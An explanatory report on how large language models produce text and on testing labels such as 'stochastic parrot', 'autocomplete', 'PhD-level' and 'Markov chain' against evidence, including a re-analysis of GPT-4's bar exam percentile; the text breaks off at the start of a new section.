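# How to judge what language models can do: evidence instead of labels

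## How a language model produces text, and the labels people give it

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. To produce new text, another program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the end and runs the model again. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are products built around such models.

Some people call language models autocomplete, stochastic parrots or Markov chains, usually to suggest that they can do less than they appear to. This report calls such labels deflationary. Others call them PhD-level, superhuman or generally intelligent, and those labels are inflationary when they suggest more than anyone has shown. Most of these phrases began with a narrower meaning, which is easier to see once you know how the models work.

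### From tokens to text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A common word like "cup" is usually one token, and a rare word is several. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers in the model, called its weights. The model uses these weights and the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution.

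Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into the" and, for simplicity, only four tokens could follow. The probabilities here are invented. The column for temperature 1 shows the model's own distribution.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 81.4% | 60% | 44.3% |
| mug | 14.1% | 25% | 28.6% |
| sink | 4.4% | 14% | 21.4% |
| piano | 0.02% | 1% | 5.7% |

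Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before the program draws a token from it. If token *i* has probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* it has probability *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) divided by the sum of *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*) over all tokens *j*. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so 0.60 becomes 0.36 and 0.01 becomes 0.0001. Dividing by the sum over all tokens, 0.4422, gives the first column. As the temperature approaches zero, the program ends up always picking the most likely token. Other rules exclude the least likely tokens instead. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With a total of 90 percent, it would keep "cup", "mug" and "sink" here and exclude "piano".

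The weights are the same in all three columns, so a bland or strange answer may come from a setting the operator chose.

If the program draws "mug", it adds the word to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the next token. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities at each step: *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁) × *P*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁). A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. Material outside the window doesn't affect the next token unless another part of the application stores it and puts it back in the window.

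A language model can use its own output as scratch paper, because each token it writes becomes input for the next step. A model asked for 17 × 24 might first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then write 408. The partial results are already in the context, so the last step is an easy addition. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought.

### Base model, post-trained model, deployed system

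Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over a very large body of existing text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the real sentence continued with "mug", which the model in the example gave 25 percent, the penalty is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 60 percent, it would be 0.51. The result is a base model, which the psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes as an approximation to the distribution of language given context rather than a table of canned completions.

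A base model continues text, which is often different from answering a question. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes typing "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire", and then with an election to Congress in 1887. When Piper asked for the answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and some old documents. A current assistant, given the same request, wrote a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes.

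The contrast may not be due only to GPT-2 being a base model, because GPT-2 is also tiny and old. Piper concedes that it is a very weak text predictor. Larger base models can do better when the prompt makes an answer the natural continuation. GPT-3, GPT-2's 2020 successor, continued a question about a Russian mercenary group with a run of further questions and answers. The demonstration therefore shows that predicting text and following instructions are different behaviours, but it does not show how much of a modern assistant's ability comes from each stage of its training.

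Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems whose answers a program can check. The last two usually involve reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Downes (2026), in *“Next-token predictor” is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, illustrates the difference with a comparison by Garrin McGoldrick. One chess program predicts the move that a grandmaster would most likely play. Another picks the move most likely to win, having also learned from games it generated through its own exploration. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

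One of Piper's readers objected that every model at every stage is still a next-token predictor, and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. That correctly describes the output, since a post-trained model still gives a probability to each possible next token. But post-training adjusts those probabilities by a different standard. After pretraining, a high probability means roughly "likely in the training text". After post-training, it also reflects which answers earned a good rating or passed a check.

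Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral core. Separate filters can be part of the deployed system, which also includes the model and its prompts, tools, memory and sampling settings. Lin illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is also in the weights. Outside groups reduced it by training the model further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

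Tools work through the same loop that produces text. The model writes a search query or a piece of code in an agreed format, the surrounding program runs it, and the result goes back into the context for the model to continue from. Lin reports that on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, a method that put search results into the prompt improved the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, by 32.6 to 49.0 percent over the same model without them. The weights were identical in both conditions, so a claim that "GPT-4" could or could not answer such questions was incomplete unless it specified whether the system included search results.

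### Where the labels come from

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) introduced the best-known label, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". That description is one sentence in a paper mostly about other things. The paper cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Bender, Gebru and colleagues also objected that text from the web overrepresents some groups and that developers were collecting more of it than they could document. They warned that readers mistake fluent text for the words of somebody accountable, and gave the example of a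 Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The paper also made a claim about ability, that language models succeed only at tasks that can be solved by manipulating linguistic form. But language models were used differently then. In an interview published as Bender, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Unsafe AI for Education*, the linguist Emily Bender recalls that in late 2020 most people used them as components of larger systems. A transcription program, for example, would use one to rank candidate word sequences. The authors thought they were "on thin ice" when they wrote about models that generate text. The phrase was meant to make vivid the idea of form without meaning. Bender explains that it never implied word-for-word copying, because "stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution.

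People on both sides have since used the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a taunt. On 20 November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a post titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). It was about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge had obtained with Anthropic's models. The title was ironic, but many readers took it literally and were indignant on the models' behalf, so Aaronson had to add a note within hours.

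The label "blurry JPEG of the Web" compares a language model to lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by discarding information. It comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. The article begins with a Xerox photocopier in Germany that stored only one copy of regions that looked similar, and so produced sharp copies that wrongly labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres each. Chiang proposed that a chatbot's invented facts are similar artifacts, because a model that keeps perhaps a hundredth of the Web must fill the gaps with something plausible. The analogy also explains why chatbots paraphrase, since the exact words are no longer there to quote. Chiang wrote that the comparison would no longer apply once models produced text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train new models on.

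Calling a language model "autocomplete" compares it to the phone feature that suggests the next word, since both predict how a text will continue. In a typical use of the label, Tyler Austin Harper writes in The Atlantic that language models write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another", a passage that The Argument quotes and criticises. Harper concludes that the systems are not smart in any recognisably human sense. Getting from the mechanism to that conclusion takes a further argument, which the word "autocomplete" does not provide.

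In probability theory, a Markov chain is a process whose next state depends, by fixed probabilities, only on its current state. The classic example in language is the n-gram model, which looks up how often each word followed the last few words in a body of text; Bender and colleagues put the usual length at five words or fewer. The formal definition is much wider and can cover a modern model with a long context window if the entire window counts as the state. Calling a modern model a Markov chain still tends to make people think of n-gram models.

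Labels that inflate a model's abilities also have a limited scope. "PhD-level" makes sense when it describes a comparison group. Lin cites a 2024 test on questions about the scientific literature in which PaperQA2, a system that finds and reads whole papers, reached 85.2 percent precision. Human experts at PhD level, with the internet and up to a week for each set of questions, reached 73.8 percent. This result covers one system and one kind of question, but when people call a model "PhD-level" in general, listeners can take the label to mean whatever they imagine a person with a doctorate can do. "Superhuman reasoner" has been broadened in a similar way. Lin's sources for such language include a 2024 paper by Brodeur and colleagues, whose title refers to superhuman performance on "the reasoning tasks of a physician".

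"General intelligence" is the vaguest of these labels. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper about GPT-4 with Sébastien Bubeck as lead author, brought it into wide use. Bubeck later debated Bender publicly on whether chatbots understand, in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*. The label is vague partly because "general" has several meanings. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates three: a system works on data outside those its makers developed it with; one type of algorithm suits many kinds of training data; or a machine learns as flexibly as people do. Evidence of generality in either of the first two senses is weak evidence that a machine learns as flexibly as people do.

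The Riemann proof also reopened the dispute over the label "artificial general intelligence". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but says artificial general intelligence has not arrived, because a human mathematician had to guide the work. His argument makes independence from human guidance part of the definition. Someone who defines the term by the range of tasks a system can do could accept all of Marcus's facts and still disagree.

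### How a phrase outgrows its meaning

Lin calls the result of this process a folk theory, an informal explanation that people use to decide how to treat a technology. People take a real feature, such as the pretraining objective, and expand it into an account of everything the system is or could become. Experts do this too, and the phrases appear in rules. Lin quotes the policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which tell authors that such systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The statement doesn't specify a task, system or error rate, so nobody could check it.

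To remedy this, Lin draws four distinctions. The first is between the training objective and the deployed system, which Harper's argument conflates. The second is between the distribution a model has learned and the samples people see. People who call models "the average of the internet" overlook this distinction, since a cautious prompt and a low temperature can make output bland even when the distribution is not. The third is between information stored in the weights, in the current context, and in outside stores such as logs and user profiles. When a chatbot recalls last week's conversation, the system has normally put a record of it back into the context without changing the weights. The fourth is between competence at a task and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of the system's own.

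The four distinctions are conceptual tools and do not measure anything. Lin also goes beyond them, for example by stating outright that current models have no consciousness and no human-like understanding. The distinctions don't establish that claim or depend on it.

### Capability and its neighbours

A capability, as used here, is something a specified system would do reliably, and not by coincidence, under conditions that allow an attempt. Arguments about labels often shift from capability to whether a model has an inner life. Bender says in the 2024 interview that when people use "stochastic parrot" as an insult, they mean that the thing has no thoughts of its own. Whether a model has an inner life and whether anyone owes it moral consideration are serious questions, but they are separate from capability. A system might find or miss an error in a contract whether or not it has experiences.

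Social harm is also a separate question from ability. The 2021 paper described emissions, unrepresentative data and missing accountability. These would be reasons for concern even with a very able model, and some would matter more if more people relied on it. Courts can settle such matters without a theory of understanding. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might itself be responsible.

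Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, when John McCarthy and three colleagues needed one heading for a varied grant proposal in 1955. Even if that is true, commercial hype doesn't show whether a product works, because a company can oversell a working product or describe a failing one modestly. The seller's motive to exaggerate is still a reason to ask for evidence.

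To judge a label, we can ask whether it changes what we should expect a language model to do. Suppose two people agree on the system, its tools and its settings, and are about to watch it attempt a task that neither has seen it try. One calls it autocomplete and the other calls it PhD-level. The labels add nothing if both people would predict the same outcome. If their predictions differ, something in one of the labels must justify the difference.

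## Find the claim inside the label

Labels such as "autocomplete" describe how a system works. People then use them to predict what the system cannot do, and the step from description to prediction needs a premise that they seldom state. Four steps bring the premise into the open:

1. Write the label as a plain description that people on both sides would accept.
2. Write the conclusion about capability that the speaker draws from it, with a particular task if possible.
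3. Supply the missing premise, the statement that would make the conclusion follow.
4. Test the premise. Apply it to another system whose abilities nobody disputes, and ask what it predicts we would observe.

Gilestro's *The Mimicry Trap* describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. If bees that learn this way are just imitating, in the sense of repeating what they saw, they should later move the same ball. When researchers tested them alone, the bees rolled the closest ball, although they had seen the demonstrator move one further away. The test showed that the bees weren't just imitating in that sense, and nobody had to decide whether bees really understand the task.

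Gilestro, a neurobiologist, sets three conditions for the evidence a sceptic demands. Somebody must be able to run the test, the same result must count as intelligence in a person or an animal, and the sceptic must name that result before the results come in. Gilestro aims these conditions at people who deny that models are intelligent, but they apply equally to enthusiasts. Anyone who calls a model superhuman should be able to name a failure that would make them withdraw the word. Objecting to a good score can be fair, since the test questions may have been in the training data, but it becomes an evasion when people raise this objection against every result without checking any of them.

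### "Autocomplete" and the word "just"

"Autocomplete" is a plain description of the token-by-token process that every model discussed here uses to write. People draw different conclusions from it. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, the computer scientist Cal Newport concluded that a system like ChatGPT "doesn't create, it imitates". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids" and said they can easily fool the uninitiated.

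The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote both remarks as examples of "Just an X" scepticism, as they call it. The sceptic gives evidence that a model is an X and concludes that it is just an X, where "just" excludes everything else it might be. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but nobody concludes that the bill is worthless or the painting ordinary, because we already know about their other properties. We know much less about the other properties of language models, so the same rhetoric is more persuasive when applied to them.

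When a label is used to draw a conclusion about capability, the missing premise might be that a system made of simple operations cannot do difficult things. That premise is false, because brains are "just neurons firing" and can prove theorems, and the best chess programs are "just arithmetic" and beat every human player. These examples refute only the general premise. A pocket calculator is also "just arithmetic" and can't play chess, so describing a system's parts this way doesn't settle what the system can do.

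A second possible premise is that systems that do the same kind of task have similar abilities. The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, whom Cappelen and Dever also quote, said prompt completion is "exactly what your mobile phone does". If the premise were true, a phone keyboard would answer a legal question about as well as ChatGPT, and anyone with a phone can check that it doesn't.

A third, more plausible premise is that a system trained to predict text will be right only where the correct continuation resembles text it has seen. An argument that states this premise no longer needs the word "autocomplete". If the premise is true, accuracy should fall when somebody changes a familiar problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Researchers can test this, and the result could go either way.

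Cappelen and Dever also consider a more ambitious version, in which next-token prediction fully explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody has shown this for language models, or anything like it for brains. They add that if "everything" includes understanding a question, the sceptic has granted that models understand, and if it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed that they don't. This dilemma works against people who deny that models understand, but a sceptic can avoid it by talking only about performance. For example, the claim "Text statistics explain these scores, so the scores will collapse on unfamiliar problems" may be true or false, but it doesn't assume that models lack understanding.

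Exposing a bad inference also doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Cappelen and Dever go on to defend the view that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, for example that it understands a question about the capital of France. A reader could accept all of this and still not know how often ChatGPT would find an error in a contract. They also warn against treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind, since children give bizarre answers and plainly have minds. But poor performance does count when we are judging capability, because the error rate is part of what we want to know.

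In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) challenge the word "just" by asking what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers developed it as one, adding colours and moulds. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and have hardly changed it since, so the philosophers would still call it a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

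This is a good reason to call a model a question answerer, but it doesn't show that the answers are right. Their own example separates function from performance, since they grant that WD-40 lubricates well even though nobody designed it for that job. A thing can also be bad at the job it was made for.

They also compare two imagined models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that label cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but can't explain how to whisk an egg. The models probably differ because they learned from different text, which the label doesn't describe.

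Grzankowski and colleagues name the AI researcher Murray Shanahan as a source of the "just" view. Shanahan had written that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate and never meant the remark reductively. A bare model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system, and even a simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full. The word fits better as developers add vision, tools and perhaps a body. Grzankowski and colleagues also quote his earlier paper's remark that next-token prediction is enough to solve previously unseen reasoning problems. So Shanahan, though cited for the deflationary label, drew nearly the opposite conclusion about capability. His clarification isn't evidence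 of capability either. "Belief" is a more appropriate word for a robot that can check the pot, but we would still have to count how often it reports the water level correctly.

### "Stochastic parrot" and the arguments from meaning

Grzankowski and colleagues note that "stochastic parrot" and "next-token predictor" are different claims. Parrots mimic sounds rather than predict words, and a machine that predicts words might in principle also use them with meaning. The parrot label describes a system that combines words by probability, without reference to what they mean. People often conclude that such a system cannot reason, or can only repeat what it has read. That follows only if reasoning and saying something new require access to meaning.

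Serious arguments support the description. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defined meaning as the relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argued that a system that sees only the forms has nothing to learn this relation from. They imagined two people on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus that taps the cable. The octopus learns which replies tend to follow which messages and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Bender and Koller were arguing about meaning, but they also predicted how such a system would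 perform, and one claim could be right and the other wrong.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, limit their claim to meaning. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, even though the same words would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. Her intention therefore helped determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to language in general, because any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages and something has to settle which one is in use. They argue that language models lack the necessary intentions, so there is no fact about what "bat" means in a model's output.

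Other philosophers dispute both that intentions are needed and that models lack them. Even if the argument succeeds, Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from these outputs. For example, someone who asks whether any mammals can fly, and reads that a bat is a mammal that can, will take "bat" to mean the animal and learn something true. The reader treats the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning.

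In one of their thought experiments, a community's language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and its texts have the same statistical patterns as English texts. They say a model trained on those texts would plausibly learn exactly the same weights and produce exactly the same outputs as a model trained on English. If meaning can change while every output stays the same, then a lack of meaning in their sense cannot by itself lower a test score.

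The premise that a task requires meaning also fails for other machines. A pocket calculator produces correct digits without meaning anything by them. A defender of the premise can say that arithmetic needs only the manipulation of form and that other tasks need more. That is reasonable if the defender lists those other tasks in advance. Otherwise, the defender can respond to every success by saying that the task needed only form.

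Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, think the parrot metaphor suited early language models but no longer fits. Newer models write out intermediate steps, check them and correct themselves, so they gain information from their own output, which parrots do not. They also worry that people who imagine a parrot will underestimate these systems and be less prepared for the risks. They still think the models lack understanding and common sense, and that improper inputs easily cause them to fail.

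Their title depends on their definition of reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information. They say reasoning can be purely behavioural, so imitating its steps can be a way of doing it. They ran no tests, so a reader who accepts this definition still needs to find out which problems a particular model solves and how often.

### Labels that describe a social role

Some criticism sounds like a judgment of what these systems can do but is about their place in society. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. People use the term for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces, generate text, and even supposedly identify criminals from photographs. Using one name for all of them suggests a single thing that can learn to do all of this.

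Her argument is about the term and what people achieve with it, such as attracting money. It matters for judging capability because a success in protein prediction is no evidence about a chatbot, so anyone making a claim about "AI" needs to name the system. But the argument doesn't limit what any one system can do. A single language model can translate, summarise and write code with the same weights, and we learn how well it does each task by testing it on that task.

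In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Similarly, a market price compresses many details about production into one number, which a buyer can use without knowing them.

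This claim is mainly about social role and is compatible with very high ability. Farrell and colleagues themselves write that prices and election results "go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people". If a market price can summarize many people's knowledge and still go beyond what each of them knows, then calling a model a summary doesn't show that it is limited to what its sources can do.

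They separately claim that models should do best in situations that are common in the training data and worst in rare or entirely new ones, because developers fit models to be accurate on average. Farrell and Shalizi repeat this in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) and add that a model may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar to it. Both claims are testable, and they would be just as worrying if models were intelligent agents, since people also tend to do worse on unfamiliar problems and don't always notice.

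### "PhD-level" and the bar exam

"PhD-level" can be an accurate comparison on a particular test, but listeners may conclude that the model can do the rest of what people with doctorates do. That conclusion assumes that anyone or anything that does as well on the test has the other abilities too. The assumption is often reasonable for people, because they acquire the abilities together during a long education, but it is unreliable for machines. A calculator multiplies large numbers better than most mathematicians and has none of their other skills. If the assumption holds for a model, the model will do about as well on the other work of people with doctorates as it did on the test.

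A famous result from 2023 shows how to check such a claim with numbers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers, with a score in the top 10 percent of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400, made up of 158 out of 200 for the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 for the essays. (The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the total as 297.)

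The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a similar figure in a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The February 2021 exam in Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 scores with other groups.

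| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figure for the whole exam comes directly from another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 287.6, and inferred the spread from pass rates in New York. His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean ((298 − 287.6) / 35), and 62 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point.

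The last row follows from counting. Of 100 first-time candidates, about 62 score below GPT-4, and about 31 fail because they score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of the 69 who pass, 62 − 31 = 31, or 45 percent, score below GPT-4. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent, but the paper's table agrees with this calculation.) GPT-4's score is the same throughout, and its rank falls by half because the comparison group changes.

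The score is also uncertain. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of answers right, almost exactly the original 75.7 percent, but the essay scores are less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar exam grading and no official scoring guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose scores had not been published, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's. The multiple-choice score also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when it was given instructions and worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on this half of the exam.

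VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the lower estimate. Martínez's figures for first-time and successful candidates depend on his assumptions, and the Illinois exam at that time was only similar to the Uniform Bar Examination. But the July chart can be read without assuming a bell curve, and it puts GPT-4 well outside the top 10 percent.

The claim that GPT-4 passed is much safer than the claim about its rank. With 158 points from multiple choice, it needed only 112 on the essays to reach 270. Martínez estimates that about 96 percent of first-time candidates score higher than that on the essays. GPT-4 would have failed only if the graders had scored its essays far too generously.

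The essay scores also test the premise behind "PhD-level". Human candidates who do well on one half of the exam tend to do well on the other. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile for multiple choice and the 15th for essays, so anyone who judged its legal writing by its multiple-choice score would have greatly overestimated it. Legal practice is even less like the multiple-choice section than the essays are. Martínez notes that the exam covers no particular state's law and that lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but any new percentile will still depend on who is in the comparison group. That detail is easy to leave out, and even Gilestro, who writes about double standards in judging intelligence, repeats the 90th percentile without naming the group.

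### Three predictions and how they fared

Bender and Koller made their 2020 argument testable in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the text "Three plus five equals", looked at five continuations, and concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. By 2022 Google researchers had trained a version of the language model PaLM further on technical documents, still by predicting text. It solved about half the problems in MATH, a collection of difficult school-competition questions, and did no worse when the researchers changed the wording or the numbers. Bender and Koller's prediction about pure language models was therefore wrong. Written text may well contain enough worked sums for a model to learn arithmetic from form alone. If so, arithmetic didn't need the connection to the world that they thought it did, although this doesn't affect their definition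 of meaning.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four who described models as cultural technologies, was blunter on his own blog. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (April 2025), he wrote that these models "aren't reasoning systems, or planning systems, or anything of that sort". If that is a prediction about performance, models should fail at long chains of new steps. Nineteen months later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. The community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so on that reading the prediction was wrong. But Shalizi attributes any appearance of reasoning to the way the models learned to predict text. If the proof is another such appearance, he was not predicting what models would produce. The milder claim,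 that models do worse on new problems than on common ones, can still be true even if they solve some very hard new problems.

Predictions made with inflationary labels have a longer record of missing their dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said there were already machines that think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon was right that a computer could do it, but he couldn't tell from the label "machines that think" how long it would take. Bender recounts that official reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973 contrasted great enthusiasm with poor results, and that funding fell sharply in both countries.

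### What each label leaves to test

| Label | True core | What it predicts about performance | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The model gives probabilities for the next token, and the text grows one token at a time | Nothing alone. If only familiar continuations come out right, accuracy falls on altered problems | The same problems before and after a change that makes the familiar answer wrong |
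| Markov chain | The formal definition can fit a model if its whole context window counts as the state | Failure only at tasks that no process of this kind can do | A proof that covers the system as people use it |
| Stochastic parrot | The model learned word patterns from text | Failure at tasks that require meaning, if somebody lists them in advance | Results on the listed tasks |
| Meaningless output | The model may lack the intentions that give a speaker's words their meaning | Nothing, since the outputs could be identical either way | Arguments about meaning; test scores cannot settle it |
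| Cultural technology | The model draws on what many other people wrote | Better results in common situations than in rare or new ones | Accuracy on common and rare tasks of equal difficulty |
| PhD-level | The model matched people with doctorates on one test | Similar results on the other work those people do | That other work, with the same graders for both |
| Top 10 percent on the bar exam | GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400, which is a pass | A higher score than nine in ten members of a named group | That group's scores, and essays marked blind by trained graders |

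## Check whether the mathematics sets a limit

Some people use mathematics to argue that language models cannot do certain things. A sound proof would be stronger evidence than any number of failed tests, because it would cover every prompt anyone could try. But a theorem applies only to systems that meet its assumptions, and the systems people use often don't.

### In what sense a language model is a Markov chain

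*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that any model that writes one token at a time from a limited context window is a Markov chain whose state is everything in the window. If the vocabulary has *T* tokens and the window holds *K* of them, the states are all the sequences of one to *K* tokens, *T* + *T*² + … + *T*^*K* in total. From each state the chain can move to *T* states, one for each token the model might add. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out when a new one is added.

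With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model of this size on a sequence of 40 digits. The rule was to write 0 if the last three digits add up to an even number, and otherwise 1. Starting from 1, 0, 0, the rule leads back to the same window after four steps:

| Window | Sum | Next digit | New window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 0 1 |
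| 0 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 0 0 |

The table of transition probabilities has 14 × 14 = 196 entries, one for each pair of states. Only 28 can be above zero, because each state has two possible successors. Zekri and colleagues filled in the table by giving the model every possible window and recording its probabilities.

GPT-3 is a Markov chain in the same sense, but nobody could write out its table. It has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, which gives about 10^9632 transitions with nonzero probability. Its training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Even if each token had filled in a different entry, together they would have covered less than one part in 10^9600 of the table. The probabilities therefore cannot be counts of what followed each state in the training text. The model computes them from its weights, including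 for states that nobody has ever written.

That computation could still be bad. A program that ignored the text and always wrote "the" would also fill in the entire table. The table is too large for GPT-3 to work by counting, but its size doesn't show how well GPT-3 generalises.

A laptop is also a Markov chain. It has a finite memory, and if nobody touches it, its next state depends only on its current one, with transition probabilities that are mostly 0 or 1. Being a Markov chain therefore doesn't prevent a system from doing anything a laptop can do.

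One consequence of the theorem does sound like a limit. A model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so after enough steps, the chance of finding a particular text in the window no longer depends on the prompt. The toy model took about 300 steps to reach this point at temperature 1 and 30 steps at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

A real model could take an extremely long time to forget its prompt. Zekri and colleagues show that after *n* steps the remaining influence of the prompt is at most (1 − 2*ε*)^(*n*/*K* − 1), with *n*/*K* rounded down, where *ε* is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in *K* steps. GPT-3 has about 10^9628 possible full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to one, so *ε* is at most 10^−9628. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee any noticeable forgetting in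 any text short enough for a person to read in a lifetime.

### Looking up what came next

People who call a model a Markov chain often mean that it looks up what came next in its training data, like an n-gram model. That is a separate claim, and we can test it with evidence.

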